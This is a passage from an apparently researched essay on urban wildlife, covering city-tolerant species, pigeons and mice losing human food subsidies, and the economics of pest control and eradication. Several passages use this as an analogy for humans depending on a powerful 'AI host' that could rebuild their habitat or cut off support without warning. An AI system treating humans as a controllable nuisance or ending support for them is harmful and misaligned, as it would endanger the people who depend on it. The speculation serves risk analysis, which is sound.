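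Brain size has been the most disputed trait. A large brain for an animal's body size is supposed to make its behaviour more flexible, which should help in a strange environment. Sayol and colleagues list eight earlier studies of birds, of which three found that bigger brains or more inventive behaviour went with urban living and five found no effect. They propose that birds with few broods in a lifetime do better in cities if they have large brains, presumably because each failed brood is a greater loss. Birds with many broods can lose some and still do well with small brains. That would explain why both crows, which have large brains, and pigeons, which have small ones, thrive in cities, and why studies that mix the two kinds of bird often find no effect. However, the estimate behind this proposal is imprecise.

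Dale and colleagues argue that brain size could seem to matter only because large-brained birds happen to be common in the countryside around a city, and so turn up in the city more often. In Oslo, brain size had no significant effect once the analysis included how common each species was outside the city, and data from six other European cities gave the same result. This criticism applies less to Sayol and colleagues, whose score already compares each bird's numbers in the city with its numbers nearby.

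There is better evidence that flexibility about where to live helps species adapt to cities than there is for any of the disputed traits. The pattern holds for birds that breed in several habitats and for bats that use several kinds of roost. But whether a trait helps depends on the environment. High nests help in cities because the danger is on the ground, and the same traits might not help around a different host.

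### Tolerance and population decline

In *Urban tolerance does not protect against population decline in North American birds*, Petrenko, Martin and colleagues (2024) compared the combined tolerance scores of 397 species with each species' average yearly change in numbers between 1993 and 2019, and found no relationship. One might expect species that can live in cities to be safer than others, since they cope with one of the most altered environments on Earth. But the result held when the researchers gave less weight to uncertain population trends and when they allowed for how closely the birds are related.

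The chimney swift nests and roosts in chimneys and is widespread in cities, but its numbers have fallen sharply, probably in part because it has fewer flying insects to eat. House finches, which are common in towns, have declined because of a bacterial disease that spreads at bird feeders. But some birds that avoid cities have recovered. Bald eagles increased after governments banned the pesticide DDT and protected birds of prey from hunters, and blue-headed vireos benefited as forest grew back on abandoned farms.

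The study shows that being able to live in one human environment gave birds no detectable protection against the other things people were doing to North America. It measured populations across most of the United States and Canada, so it does not show that tolerant birds are declining inside cities.

### Counting only the survivors

Suppose people build over the habitat of 100 species. Sixty disappear from the area, 25 survive in small numbers in parks and along streams, and 15 thrive in the streets. These numbers are invented, but a 60 per cent loss is within the range that studies of birds have found.

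Someone who later walks through the streets sees all 15 of the thriving species and perhaps 5 of the 25 that are struggling. Since 15 of these 20 species are thriving, the walker might conclude that a species has a 75 per cent chance of doing well when a city replaces its habitat. The true figure is 15 per cent, because the original 100 species also included 20 struggling ones that the walker missed and 60 that are gone. The walker could misjudge survival in the same way, since every species in view has survived but only 40 of the original 100 have. This is selection bias, since whether a species enters the sample depends on the success the walker is trying to estimate.

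Most people's experience of urban wildlife has this bias. Sayol and colleagues call urban-tolerant species the "slim fraction of biodiversity" that most people often meet. We can learn from rats, pigeons and other familiar city animals how a species can live off a host, but not how likely a species is to succeed at it.

An argument that humans could live around AI systems because rats live around humans is based only on a species that adapted. The comparison should instead include all the species whose habitat a more powerful species has rebuilt, including those that vanished. Humans might do better or worse than the average for that group, depending on their traits and on what the AI systems built.

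### Cities as refuges

Spotswood and colleagues argue that ecologists have underrated cities. They accept that urbanisation harms biodiversity overall, but point out that cities can help particular species and sometimes whole regions. Myla Aronson, who led the study of urban birds and plants, co-wrote the review.

Whether animals do better in a city depends largely on the land around it. Bumblebee colonies in south-east England reproduced better in urban sites than on farmland, where bees can face pesticides and a shortage of flowers. During a drought in India, many Hanuman langurs died in a wildlife sanctuary, while those in nearby Jodhpur ate irrigated plants and food from people and had no such die-off. Parks in New York feed songbirds migrating along a coast with long built-up stretches. Cities also contain some of the last habitat of rare species, and Aronson and colleagues found 36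 threatened bird species and 65 threatened plant species on their lists of city species.

These examples are good evidence that cities contain wildlife, but weaker evidence that wild species can live in what people build, because much of that wildlife depends on land that people have not built over. Many city species lists include everything inside the administrative boundary, which often takes in the outskirts. In Melbourne, reserves protect 234 native plant species in remnants of a grassland that people have almost entirely cleared elsewhere. Across the cities that Aronson and colleagues studied, bird species density was lower where buildings and roads covered more of the land, and plant species density was higher where more of the original vegetation remained.

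## What happens to dependent species when people leave or change their technology

A population depends on people if losing the subsidy they provide would cause it to decline. Fawthrop and colleagues add that the reliance must last for generations. Researchers would judge dependence by monitoring populations and modelling their births and deaths, and would have to decide for each species how large a decline counts.

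When people leave or change their technology, a dependent species may go extinct or survive in much smaller numbers. Suppose a town has 10,000 pigeons, and the seeds in its parks and nearby fields could feed 4,000. If people stopped dropping food, the population would shrink towards 4,000 and could stay there indefinitely. If the seeds could feed only 40, one hard winter might kill them all. Fawthrop and colleagues list as an open question why some dependent populations would die out while others would persist in smaller numbers.

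People rarely cut off a subsidy as an experiment. Most of the evidence comes from times when they did so for their own reasons, and other things usually changed at the same time.

### When people withdraw

Singapore's hawker centres are open-sided halls where people buy cooked food from stalls and eat at shared tables. Feral pigeons, Javan mynas and house crows come for the leftovers. From 7 April to 1 June 2020, the government banned people from eating there to slow the spread of COVID-19, as part of a lockdown called the Circuit Breaker.

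Soh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Restricted human activities shift the foraging strategies of feral pigeons* that pigeon numbers fell progressively at open food centres and feeding hotspots when human activities were restricted. Fawthrop and colleagues put the fall at the food centres at more than 50 per cent and write that the loss of food "likely" caused it. Changes in the amount of food predicted changes in the number of pigeons, most strongly at the feeding hotspots. The remaining pigeons spent more time foraging and moving and less time resting, which Soh and colleagues thought would probably reduce their breeding.

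A follow-up study, *Urban bird commensals maintain coexistence under extreme food shortages* (2024), surveyed 63 hawker centres four times. The first survey was in late 2019, before the pandemic. The second and third, in May 2020 and in May and June 2021, took place during bans on eating in. The fourth was in September 2021, just after the government began enforcing a rule requiring diners to return their trays and crockery. Pigeons and Javan mynas declined during the bans, and enforcement of the tray rule also kept birds away.

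The repetition makes coincidence unlikely, since a disease outbreak or a poor breeding season would have had to occur each time the food was cut. The evidence would be stronger if some centres had stayed open for comparison, or if all the surveys had taken place in the same season. Soh and colleagues warn that flock size and time of day affected what the pigeons ate, so the lockdown may not explain every change in behaviour.

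The follow-up study counted birds only inside the centres and within 10 metres of them, so these results do not show that half of Singapore's pigeons died. Its May 2020 counts took place four to six weeks into the lockdown, too soon for a lack of new chicks to halve the number of adults, so the missing adults had died or gone elsewhere. Many had probably moved, since the study also found that pigeons fed more on the grass verges outside when food was short.

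By contrast, *Screening of Healthy Feral Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, a study of disease in Zurich's pigeons, reports a gamekeeper's observation that the birds ranged into the countryside for food when the pandemic left fewer scraps in the city. *Spatio-temporal use of the urban habitat by feral pigeons (Columba livia)* (Rose, Nagel and Haag-Wackernagel, 2006) had already noted that feral pigeons have kept some of their wild ancestors' foraging behaviour, including flights to farmland.

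*Human activities and landscape features interact to closely define the distribution*, a genetic study of Singapore's pigeons, found relatively little dispersal between colonies. This is weaker evidence against movement than it seems, because genetic data reflect where birds breed, and a pigeon can fly some distance to feed and still return to its own colony to nest.

A slower decline in Basel is better evidence that food limits the size of a whole population, because it lasted long enough for births and deaths to matter. The Zurich study reports that Basel's pigeon population fell from about 20,000 to 10,000 in 50 months, or about 15 per cent a year, after the city banned public feeding, educated residents and set up pigeon lofts. But staff at such lofts can replace eggs with dummies, so less food may not have been the only cause. Similarly, Mothership's *50% dip in pigeon population in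 areas that piloted pigeon control plan* (2025) describes a more recent pilot in Singapore that combined better waste management and less feeding with direct control of the birds, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to less food.

Together, the city studies are strong evidence that food determines where pigeons gather and moderate evidence that it determines how many there are. None shows what would happen if people left permanently.

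### The two mice of St Kilda

By 1930 only 36 people remained on St Kilda, a group of islands 41 miles west of North Uist in the Outer Hebrides, and they asked to be evacuated. They left behind two kinds of mouse. The house mouse was larger than those on the mainland and had evolved into a subspecies found nowhere else. People had probably brought the field mouse to the islands too, perhaps more than a thousand years earlier.

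The field mouse is still there, but the house mouse died out. According to the Museums of the University of St Andrews, which hold a specimen, it lasted eight years after the evacuation. Bicknell, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Stable isotopes reveal the importance of seabirds and marine foods*, write only that it became extinct soon afterwards.

The museums attribute the extinction to the mouse's reliance on human habitation for food. But the Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice* describes the causes as "not precisely known" and suggests that field mice may have moved into the house mice's habitat and somehow prevented them from breeding.

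The island had plenty of food a mouse could eat. Bicknell and colleagues analysed isotopes in the blood of 588 field mice and found that those living among the main seabird colonies got much of their food from seabirds, especially in the breeding season. The researchers could not tell whether the mice killed the birds or scavenged dead ones and scraps. Elsewhere on the island, field mice had access to plants, invertebrates and dead sheep.

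House mice can live on such food too. Sailors accidentally introduced them in the nineteenth century to Gough Island in the South Atlantic, which has no field mice. Discover Wildlife's *House mice are eating seabird chicks at "an alarming rate"* reports that the house mice have learned to eat eggs and chicks and have grown 50 per cent larger than average, and that the island's birds lose about two million chicks a year to them.

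So St Kilda's house mice may have died out because, without people, they lost their advantage over a competitor that already had the wild food. On Fair Isle, where people still live, both species survive. *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers* (Weissbrod et al., 2017) reports a similar pattern in mouse remains from Ain Mallaha, a prehistoric settlement in the Levant. House mice displaced wild mice there when people occupied the site heavily, and lost out to them when people moved around more.

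Distance is another possible cause. The seabird colonies on St Kilda are mostly in the west of the main island, while the village was in the south-east, and Bicknell and colleagues note that escarpments or unsuitable ground separate the two. House mice in the abandoned cottages may never have reached the colonies, the richest source of food on the island.

There is a strong case that the evacuation triggered the mice's extinction, because they had lived on the island long enough to become a distinct subspecies and then disappeared within a few years of people leaving. It is much less clear how the departure killed them. If the cause was competition, whether a population can survive without its host depends partly on which other species already use the remaining resources.

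### When people change their technology

Hosts can also remove a subsidy without leaving. House sparrows in towns once fed on grain that horses spilled from their nosebags or passed undigested in their dung. People replaced horses with motor vehicles, which were more useful to them, and the food disappeared from the streets.

In *English Sparrow and Motor Cars* (1921), Bergtold wrote that he often walked a mile or more through the business streets of an American city without seeing or hearing a single sparrow. Fifteen years earlier, the trees and lawn around the courthouse opposite his office had been "simply alive" with them. In *Decline of the House Sparrow*, Summers-Smith dates a major decline in Britain to the 1920s, when engines replaced horses, and reports that it was worst in built-up areas. Numbers then settled at a lower level.

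The loss of horses was probably the main cause of the decline. The timing fits, the mechanism is obvious, and the decline was greatest where one would expect. But nobody recorded it well, and Bergtold only compared what he saw on his walks with what he remembered of one city. Motor vehicles also changed more than the food supply. Stables closed, which may have removed nest sites as well as grain, and traffic made the streets more dangerous. We therefore cannot tell from the surviving evidence how much of the decline was due to hunger.

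Sparrows survived the loss of horses from towns because they could still nest in roofs and eat household scraps, and because people later began to put out food for garden birds.

Sparrow numbers began a second decline in the 1970s, which is harder to explain even though ornithologists monitored it closely. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) reports in *House Sparrow* that by 2000 sparrows had declined by 47 per cent in rural areas and by about 60 per cent in towns and suburbs. Summers-Smith reports that numbers on farmland fell by about 60 per cent between 1979 and 1995, then stabilised.

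According to the BTO, the evidence suggests that more intensive agriculture left sparrows on farms with less food, so fewer survived. Poorer breeding may also have contributed to the decline. Farmers, like drivers, had changed their methods for their own benefit.

In towns, poor breeding may have been the main problem, but its causes are less clear. BTO's *Avian malaria-mediated population decline of a widespread iconic bird species* describes a study that implicates avian malaria in the decline of London's sparrows. The disease was probably in Britain before the decline began, so its presence alone cannot explain the timing. The BTO suggests that habitat loss within cities may have isolated sparrow colonies, leaving birds with less genetic diversity and weaker immune systems. If so, malaria may have killed birds already made vulnerable by changes to buildings and gardens.

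A single nationwide cause is unlikely because the trend varied so much by region. Between the mid-1990s and the late 2000s, sparrows declined most around London and in eastern Britain but increased in parts of the west. The evidence about causes is fairly good for farmland but poor for towns. Even with decades of counts, nobody can fully explain why British towns lost more than half their sparrows, and the changes responsible may each have been too small for anyone to notice.

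A change in technology can also shift a subsidy from one species to another. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues describe how the most common rodent species changes as concrete buildings replace wooden ones. Black rats climb, brown rats burrow and house mice live in crevices, so each suits a different kind of structure. A city could hold as much food and shelter as before and still become a much worse place for one of the three. The evidence is a correlation over long periods, during which storage practices, trade and competition between the species also changed.

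### Did any population outlive its subsidy?

Fawthrop and colleagues use the common weasel (*Mustela nivalis*) in Israel as an example of a population losing its dependence on people. Their chart shows it remaining genetically distinct from its ancestors but no longer relying on human resources after people change how they use the land. This would make it a rare example of a commensal returning to independent life. But elsewhere in the paper, they write that the population "may have been" commensal and is now locally extinct, even though people still live there.

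The other evidence supports the weasel's extinction in Israel. *Weasels (Mustela nivalis) from the Hellenistic well at Shaar-Ha'amaqim* (Bar-Oz, Segal and Dayan, 2000) reports three weasel skulls and an arm bone from an underground cistern of about 250 to 150 BCE. Other weasel bones from the region date back to about 9000 BCE. The species does not live in Israel today, although *Carnivores of Syria* (Masseti, 2009) reports it in Lebanon and northern Syria.

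Nobody knows when the weasel disappeared. The naturalist Henry Baker Tristram reported weasels near Mount Tabor in 1884. Harrison and Lewis, in *A Note on the Occurrence of the Weasel*, thought he was unlikely to have been mistaken, but knew of no later confirmation. The animals could have vanished at any time over some two thousand years, so there are many possible causes, including changes in climate, farming and prey. It is also uncertain whether they ever depended on people. The weasel is therefore weak evidence about dependence, and it is not an example of survival.

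The mice on Gough Island are a better example. Their ancestors arrived on ships, where they probably ate the crew's stores, and the mice now live on an island with almost no people. The dingo, which descends from domestic dogs, is another.

These successful cases have the same selection bias as the familiar animals of city streets. Ships must have left mice and rats on many shores where they soon died, and a failed colony of mice seldom leaves any record. Gough shows that a commensal can become independent, but not how often that happens.

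### What protects a dependent population

Fawthrop and colleagues expect a population's response to depend on the type and number of resources it uses. Having several resources helps only if one can replace another. Sparrows that lost the horses' grain could eat scraps instead. But a species that needs two different things can fail if it loses either. Barn swallows, for example, need buildings to nest in and insects to eat, and extra insects can't make up for a missing nest site.

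Substitutes also have to be independent of one another. If one host supplies them all, a large enough change in that host can remove them all. Singapore's lockdown, called the Circuit Breaker, reduced the food at tables and at feeding hotspots at the same time. Javan mynas found an alternative at first, as Soh and colleagues saw more of them at refuse collection centres during the lockdown, but the waste there also came from people.

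Predators that eat commensals depend on people indirectly, and some can switch to other prey. Volunteers watched live video from peregrine falcon nests in 27 English cities between 2020 and 2022. During lockdowns, London's peregrines ate a smaller proportion of pigeons and caught more starlings and parakeets. Down To Earth's *How COVID lockdowns triggered changes in peregrine falcon diets* puts the drop in pigeons at 15 per cent. Brandon Mak, one of the researchers, suggested in the University of Bristol's *London falcons ate fewer pigeons during lockdowns* that peregrines in large cities may be more vulnerable than others to changes in human activity, because their prey relies on it.

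A species with a surviving wild population can outlast the loss of human support, even if the animals that depended on people do not. If people abandoned every building, the German cockroach would probably disappear from most of the world, while its close relatives in Asian fields would survive. The St Kilda subspecies of house mouse had no other population and died out after people evacuated the islands, but the species survived elsewhere. The black rats of medieval Europe likewise came from a different population than those of Roman Europe.

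For humans, the equivalent of a wild population would be communities that could still feed themselves without anything from an AI host. They would protect the human species only if the host had left them enough usable land, and they would do little for people elsewhere who had come to rely on the host's by-products.

Mobile animals can look for food elsewhere. Hulme-Beaman and colleagues cite brown rats on farmland that travel 3 to 6 km in a night to feed at refuse sites, and house mice that leave harvested fields for grain stores, towns and even woods. House sparrows travel much less, and BTO ringing data suggest that they moved shorter distances in 2010 than in 1970. Sparrows in a declining colony are therefore less likely to reach a better place, and new birds are less likely to join them.

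Moving helps only when conditions are better somewhere else. Zurich's pigeons could fly to fields the lockdown had not affected. If a host quickly rebuilt most of the planet, far fewer such places would remain, so moving would protect humans less than it has protected pigeons.

Fast breeding helps a population recover after a temporary loss. Places where people live change abruptly, and Hulme-Beaman and colleagues argue that the animals that do best there can usually rebound from small numbers and recolonise repeatedly. House mice, for example, have large litters and can breed all year. Some feral dog populations, however, cannot replace their own losses and persist only because new strays keep joining them. These populations would disappear if people stopped losing or abandoning dogs, even if the food supply stayed the same.

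Humans breed slowly compared with mice. A woman seldom has more than one child a year, and children take well over a decade to mature. A mouse population that lost most of its members can recover within a year or two, but a human population would need generations.

The last possible protection is time to adjust, and these cases provide the least evidence for it. Motor vehicles replaced horses over a couple of decades, perhaps ten sparrow generations, and sparrows persisted, but they had other subsidies throughout. St Kilda's house mice may have had eight years, or many mouse generations, and still died out. Extra time helps only if there is something else to live on and the population can use it.

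If people knew that a subsidy was about to end, they could store food and plan ahead far better than any mouse. But a host that ended it for its own reasons might give no warning. The people of St Kilda chose to leave and knew when they were going, but the mice in their houses lost their food without warning.

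## When a nuisance species is tolerated, controlled or eradicated

People left St Kilda, and replaced horses with motor vehicles, for reasons unrelated to mice or sparrows, but they also act against some animals deliberately. A species is a nuisance if its host judges it harmful enough to act against. Control is repeated action that keeps a population down without eliminating it. Eradication removes every individual from an area and stops the species from returning.

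### When control is worth its cost

Farmers put up with many insects that damage their crops because killing them would cost more than it saved. In 1959, the entomologist Vernon Stern and three colleagues coined the term "economic injury level" for the lowest pest density at which the damage justifies the cost of control (Alston, 2011, *Pest Management Decision-Making*).

Suppose N animals live on a farm and each causes a loss of L dollars a year. A year's control costs C dollars and removes a share K of the animals before they do any harm, so it prevents losses of N × L × K. Control breaks even when N × L × K = C, which gives the economic injury level:

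N = C / (L × K)

If control costs $1,000, each animal causes $50 of damage and the treatment removes 80 per cent of them, control breaks even at 1,000 / (50 × 0.8) = 25 animals. A farmer with 20 animals would spend $1,000 to prevent $800 of damage, and would do better to leave them alone. With 40 animals, the same treatment would prevent $1,600 of damage.

Cheaper control lowers the number of animals worth tolerating. If the treatment cost $200, that number would fall to five, and below $40 even a farm with a single animal would be worth treating, though the animals were no more harmful than before. But by this calculation, a species that causes no loss is not worth controlling at any density, as long as control costs something.

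The loss per animal, L, depends on prices as well as on the animal. *Stochastic modeling of economic injury levels* gives a fuller formula that splits L into the price of the crop, the injury each pest causes, and the damage from each unit of injury. If the price of a crop doubles, a farmer should tolerate half as many of the same insects.

Real damage is often less regular. Picanço Filho, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Injury Levels and Economic Thresholds for Leucoptera coffeella*, calculated the economic injury level for a moth whose larvae tunnel through coffee leaves. In records from seven large Brazilian fields, losses rose roughly with the square of the infestation. The crop lost 0.73 per cent of its yield when larvae had mined 5 per cent of the leaves, and 6.56 per cent when they had mined 15 per cent. On conventional farms, the injury level was 14.65 per cent of leaves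 if workers sprayed by hand and 13.34 per cent if they used tractors, which cost less. Cheaper control should lower the level, as it did here, but the difference is within the margin of error. It is small partly because, when losses rise with the square of density, halving the cost of control lowers the level by only about 29 per cent.

The loss need not be financial. Alston also describes an "aesthetic-injury level" for cases where people act because of how a pest looks rather than what it costs them. A householder may call an exterminator about one cockroach that has eaten a few crumbs. L therefore covers whatever the host minds, and the host can be wrong about it. The animals' own interests count only if the host cares about them, in which case killing them raises C.

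### What eradication requires

A host has to pay for control again and again. Eradication would end the expense, but it is much harder. Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, argue that it can succeed only if three conditions hold:

- People remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density.
- No animals arrive from elsewhere.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk from the methods in use.

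A campaign must meet all of these conditions to succeed. Bomford and O'Brien concluded that few species or places in Australia met all three, and reported that nobody had yet eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

The share of animals that people must remove depends on how fast the population grows. Let λ (lambda) be the factor by which it multiplies in a year without control, so that λ = 1.2 means growth of 20 per cent. A population of N animals becomes λN. If people then remove a share p, λN(1 − p) animals remain. The population stays level when λN(1 − p) = N, which gives

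p = 1 − 1/λ

To shrink a population, people must remove more animals each year than it adds. Feral horses breed slowly, increasing by about 20 per cent a year in culled populations, so people must remove more than 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 per cent, of the animals. Feral pigs increase by about 86 per cent a year, which raises the threshold to 46 per cent.

Some animals require far more. *On rate of increase (r)* used counts of wild populations in Australia to estimate the share of a population that people would have to kill or sterilise each year to stop it growing when its growth is fastest, as can happen after a large cull. The share was 65 per cent for foxes and 97 per cent for house mice.

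| Animal | Yearly growth (λ) | Share to remove each year |
|---|---|---|
| Feral horses | 1.20 | 17% |
| Feral goats | 1.75 | 43% |
| Feral pigs | 1.86 | 46% |
| Foxes | about 2.9 | 65% |
| House mice | about 33 | 97% |

The growth rates for horses, goats and pigs come from Bomford and O'Brien. Those for foxes and mice were calculated from the estimated shares by working backwards through the formula.

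Age at first breeding is a good guide to where a mammal falls in this range. Hone, Duncan and Forsyth's *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals* compared 64 species and found that the share people must remove falls steeply as females' age at first breeding rises. Its estimates for individual species were imprecise, but the overall pattern means late-maturing animals are much easier to wipe out.

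Eradication can take a very long time if hunters remove only slightly more than the required share each year. Suppose 10,000 goats have a λ of 1.75. If hunters kill half of them each year, each year's population is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 times the last, and it takes about 69 years to get down to one goat. If they kill 80 per cent, the factor is 0.35 and it takes about nine years. *Modeling species co‐occurrence effects to inform invasive barred owl management* found a similar contrast in a model of barred owls, which are displacing the northern spotted owl in western North America. Culling 45 per cent of the barred owls a year would take 110 years to clear them from the spotted owls' sites, while culling 80 per cent could take as little as 20.

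### The last animals

These calculations assume that the rates of growth and removal stay constant, but both usually change in the animals' favour as numbers fall. The survivors have more food, so they breed faster and fewer of them die. Hunters also need longer to find each one.

Hunters took 12 years to eradicate the goats on Raoul Island, which is part of New Zealand and covers about 29 km². The goats that survived each year's cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation also grew back, which made hunting harder and gave the goats enough food to double their birth rate. Finding and removing the last goat took 1,000 days of hunting, and the last five cost $10,000 each.

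Five goats do very little damage to an island. Someone who compared costs and damage one year at a time would have stopped removing goats long before so few were left, because the population was already far below the economic injury level. Eradication makes financial sense only to a host that counts the damage the goats' descendants would do. A host that discounts the future heavily gives that damage less weight, so it would only control some species that a more patient host would eradicate. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, preventing $1,000 of damage in 30 years' time is worth only about $57 today. In a hypothetical example from Bomford and O'Brien, eradication paid for itself within 30 years at a discount rate of zero but not at 10 per cent.

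Weak control can continue indefinitely without reducing a population much further. Suppose a population of 800 animals grows by 11 per cent a year, and would grow faster if it were smaller. If people kill 10 per cent each year, the population will settle near 800, and they will in effect be harvesting it. The ecologist Graeme Caughley, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, thought most attempts at eradication had turned into "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

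Some species have habits that make the last animals easier to find. Goats seek each other's company, so hunters can release a radio-collared "Judas goat" and follow it to the survivors. This works less well for feral pigs because they are less sociable. On Kapiti Island in New, Zealand, it took a combination of traps, poison and trained dogs to reach every brushtail possum, because no single method reached them all.

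### The record on islands

Most successful eradications have taken place on islands, because the sea makes it much easier to stop animals from returning. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 completed attempts in which the animals did not later reinvade, 1,081 (88 per cent) succeeded.

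More than half of the attempts targeted rats, which people removed with the same 88 per cent success rate, almost always by poisoning. The rate for house mice was lower, at 73 per cent. Commensals that thrive almost everywhere people live can evidently be eradicated from small islands most of the time.

The 88 per cent figure leaves out 167 cases in which the animals came back. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 78 per cent. The figure also covers only islands that people chose to treat, presumably because they thought they could succeed there, and Spatz and colleagues warn that conservationists underreport failures. Most of the islands were small, and half of the successful rat eradications covered about 10 hectares or less. The record shows that people can reliably eradicate rats from small, isolated places, but the 88 per cent rate can't be assumed to hold for all islands.

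Even a large population can be eradicated if every animal is within reach. Ilha do Meio, an uninhabited Brazilian island of 18 hectares, had 540 black rats per hectare, nearly 10,000 in all. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* (Micheletti, Mello and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team put poison in hundreds of bait stations and changed the design after crabs and mould spoiled the bait. The density fell to 3.5 rats per hectare in about two months and to zero within five. The project cost about $60,000.

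An eradication campaign can come close to success and still fail, as one did on Henderson Island in the South Pacific. In August 2011, helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on the 43 km² island to kill Pacific rats, which eat seabird chicks there. Staff stayed for three months and saw no rats, but a visitor saw one the following March. The rat population has since recovered to between 50,000 and 100,000.

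In *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016) investigated what had gone wrong. DNA comparisons showed that the rats descended from Henderson's own population, not from rats that had arrived from other islands. To estimate how many had survived, they compared the frequencies of genetic variants in 50 rats caught before the bait drop and 83 caught afterwards. These frequencies shift by chance when only a few animals survive, and the fewer the survivors, the larger the shift. The best estimate was about 50 effective breeders, which implies 60 to 80 rats in total, although the margin of error was wide.

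If the population before the bait drop was as large as it is now, the poison killed more than 99.8 per cent of the rats, but the campaign had almost no lasting effect. Amos and colleagues also fed measured doses of the poison to rats caught in 2013 and found no sign of resistance. The survivors had probably eaten too little bait or none.

*The LAST Mile* (Birand, Hay and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures like this often have no single cause. Some rodents avoid the bait, other animals eat it first, or it doesn't cover all the ground. Recent failures include those on Midway Atoll and on Gough Island, where the mice that once lived off ships' stores had already survived the loss of their host.

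Birand and colleagues propose eliminating the survivors by releasing genetically modified males, because a female that avoids poison will still mate. In one version, any female that became pregnant by such a male would die, so avoiding bait would no longer protect her. In a computer model of an island with 11,000 mice, poison followed by repeated releases eradicated the population in under 2.3 years. Nobody has yet made such a mouse, and the result depends on the model's assumptions about how many mice managers could detect and how often they could release males.

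### Campaigns on larger areas

People have also removed some species from parts of much larger land masses. Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues (2016), in *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe*, found 15 such campaigns in Britain, Ireland and Belgium, and classed 12 as successful. The largest successful campaign for which they give full figures was against the coypu, a big South American rodent that had escaped from fur farms. Trappers removed 34,822 coypus from eastern England between 1981 and 1989, leaving none.

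A government campaign against American mink in Britain between 1964 and 1969 failed. Mink breed more slowly than coypu, so by the removal formula alone they should have been easier to remove. But they disperse much further, and mink farms were still operating, so more could escape. Trappers also put in only about one twenty-fourth as much effort per square kilometre, working the equivalent of 77 years over 184,000 km², compared with 192 years over 19,210 km² for coypu. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the mink's survival was due to the animal and how much to the weakness of the campaign.

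Robertson and colleagues found that the area covered predicted the labour a successful campaign needed, and that adding the number of animals removed did not significantly improve the prediction. Trappers have to search the whole area, so a widespread species takes a lot of labour to eradicate even where it is rare.

Stopping animals from returning is harder still where they can arrive with traded goods. Bomford and O'Brien cite 27 "successful" eradications of insects in California, but 15 of them were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly.

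### Why rats persist in cities

Rats in cities meet none of Bomford and O'Brien's three conditions for eradication. Plentiful food lets the survivors of a poisoning campaign breed quickly. Rats from the next block or sewer can replace the dead, and some rats live in places that exterminators never treat.

*Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming* (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) estimates trends in 16 cities, most of them in the United States, from 7 to 17 years of public complaints and inspections. Rats increased in 11 cities, including Washington, New York and Amsterdam. They declined in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas and St Louis. The increases came despite costly efforts to kill rats, and the paper cites an estimate that the world spends about $500 million a year on control. It reports that cities have mostly relied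 on poison and traps rather than on removing food and shelter.

Rats increased most in cities that had warmed most, had less vegetation and had denser human populations. Warmth could help rats by lengthening the season in which they forage above ground and breed. But the study compared only 16 cities, and some of these correlations could be coincidental. A city's wealth did not correlate with its trend in rat numbers, which suggests that money alone does not solve the problem, though wealth is a poor measure of what a city spends on controlling them.

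The study does not show that killing rats is useless, because it did not compare cities that made more effort with cities that made less. Rats might have increased even faster without control. The study also relied on complaints, which rise if people become more willing to report rats. However, earlier work found that sightings match trapping results fairly well, which gives some reason to believe the trends.

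Cutting the food supply reduces a rat population's growth rate as well as its size. If less food lowered the yearly growth factor, λ, from 5 to 2, people would have to kill 50 per cent of the rats each year to stop growth, instead of 80 per cent. If λ fell below 1, the population would shrink without any killing.

New York City used to let residents leave food waste on the pavement in plastic bags, which rats can chew through. In November 2024, it began requiring bins for smaller residential buildings. A year later, the New York City Department of Sanitation's *NYC Rats Are Fleeing* (2025) reported that rat sightings had fallen by more than 20 per cent, with every month lower than the same month a year before. Human Progress' *New York City Reports Fewer Rat Sightings* (2026) quotes a news report that sightings in the first seven months of 2026 were another 22 per cent lower than in the same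 months of 2025.

The city is now extending the scheme. Quigley (2026), in *Trash containers take over Brooklyn parking spaces*, reports that in October the city began installing more than 700 large sealed containers in part of Brooklyn, for buildings with more than 30 homes. They could take up about 768 of the area's 23,795 street parking spaces. Losing parking is another drawback of control, and residents who value it may think the loss too great.

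The decline in sightings is encouraging because it has lasted well over a year and followed a long rise, but it is weaker evidence that there are fewer rats. People may see fewer rats when there are no bags on the pavement to attract them, even if many survive elsewhere, just as Singapore's pigeons left the food centres without necessarily dying. The department that runs the scheme also has an interest in crediting it for the decline. Trapping surveys in areas that received bins at different times would be a better test.

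Chicago has relied more on poison. *Chicago’s Infamous Rat Problem Won’t Go Away Under Current Plan, Audit Finds* (Myers, July 2026) describes an audit by the city's inspector general of rat control from July 2023 to July 2024. Workers had mostly poisoned rats case by case instead of monitoring conditions and setting thresholds for action. The inspector general concluded that the programme was unlikely to control the population in the long term.

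Urban foxes benefit from immigration in the same way. Killing them has not produced lasting reductions in British towns, because foxes from neighbouring areas soon take over the empty territories. The Australian estimates also suggest that the killing rate is not the only obstacle. Control efforts there often killed more than the 65 per cent of foxes that should stop the population growing, but foxes remain widespread, probably because they move into the cleared areas or because people stop too soon.

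### How control selects for resistance

Repeated control can also change the animals. Suppose 10 rats in a population of 1,000 carry a trait that protects them from a poison. The poison kills 90 per cent of the others, leaving 99 vulnerable rats and 10 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. If numbers recover to 1,000 in the same proportions and people use the poison again, about half of the survivors will be resistant. This example assumes that resistant rats breed as well as the others and always pass the trait on, and real resistance usually spreads more slowly.

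Brown rats resistant to warfarin, a poison that stops blood from clotting, turned up in Scotland in 1958, less than ten years after the poison came into wide use. Manufacturers developed stronger poisons of the same type, and some rats have since become resistant to several of those.

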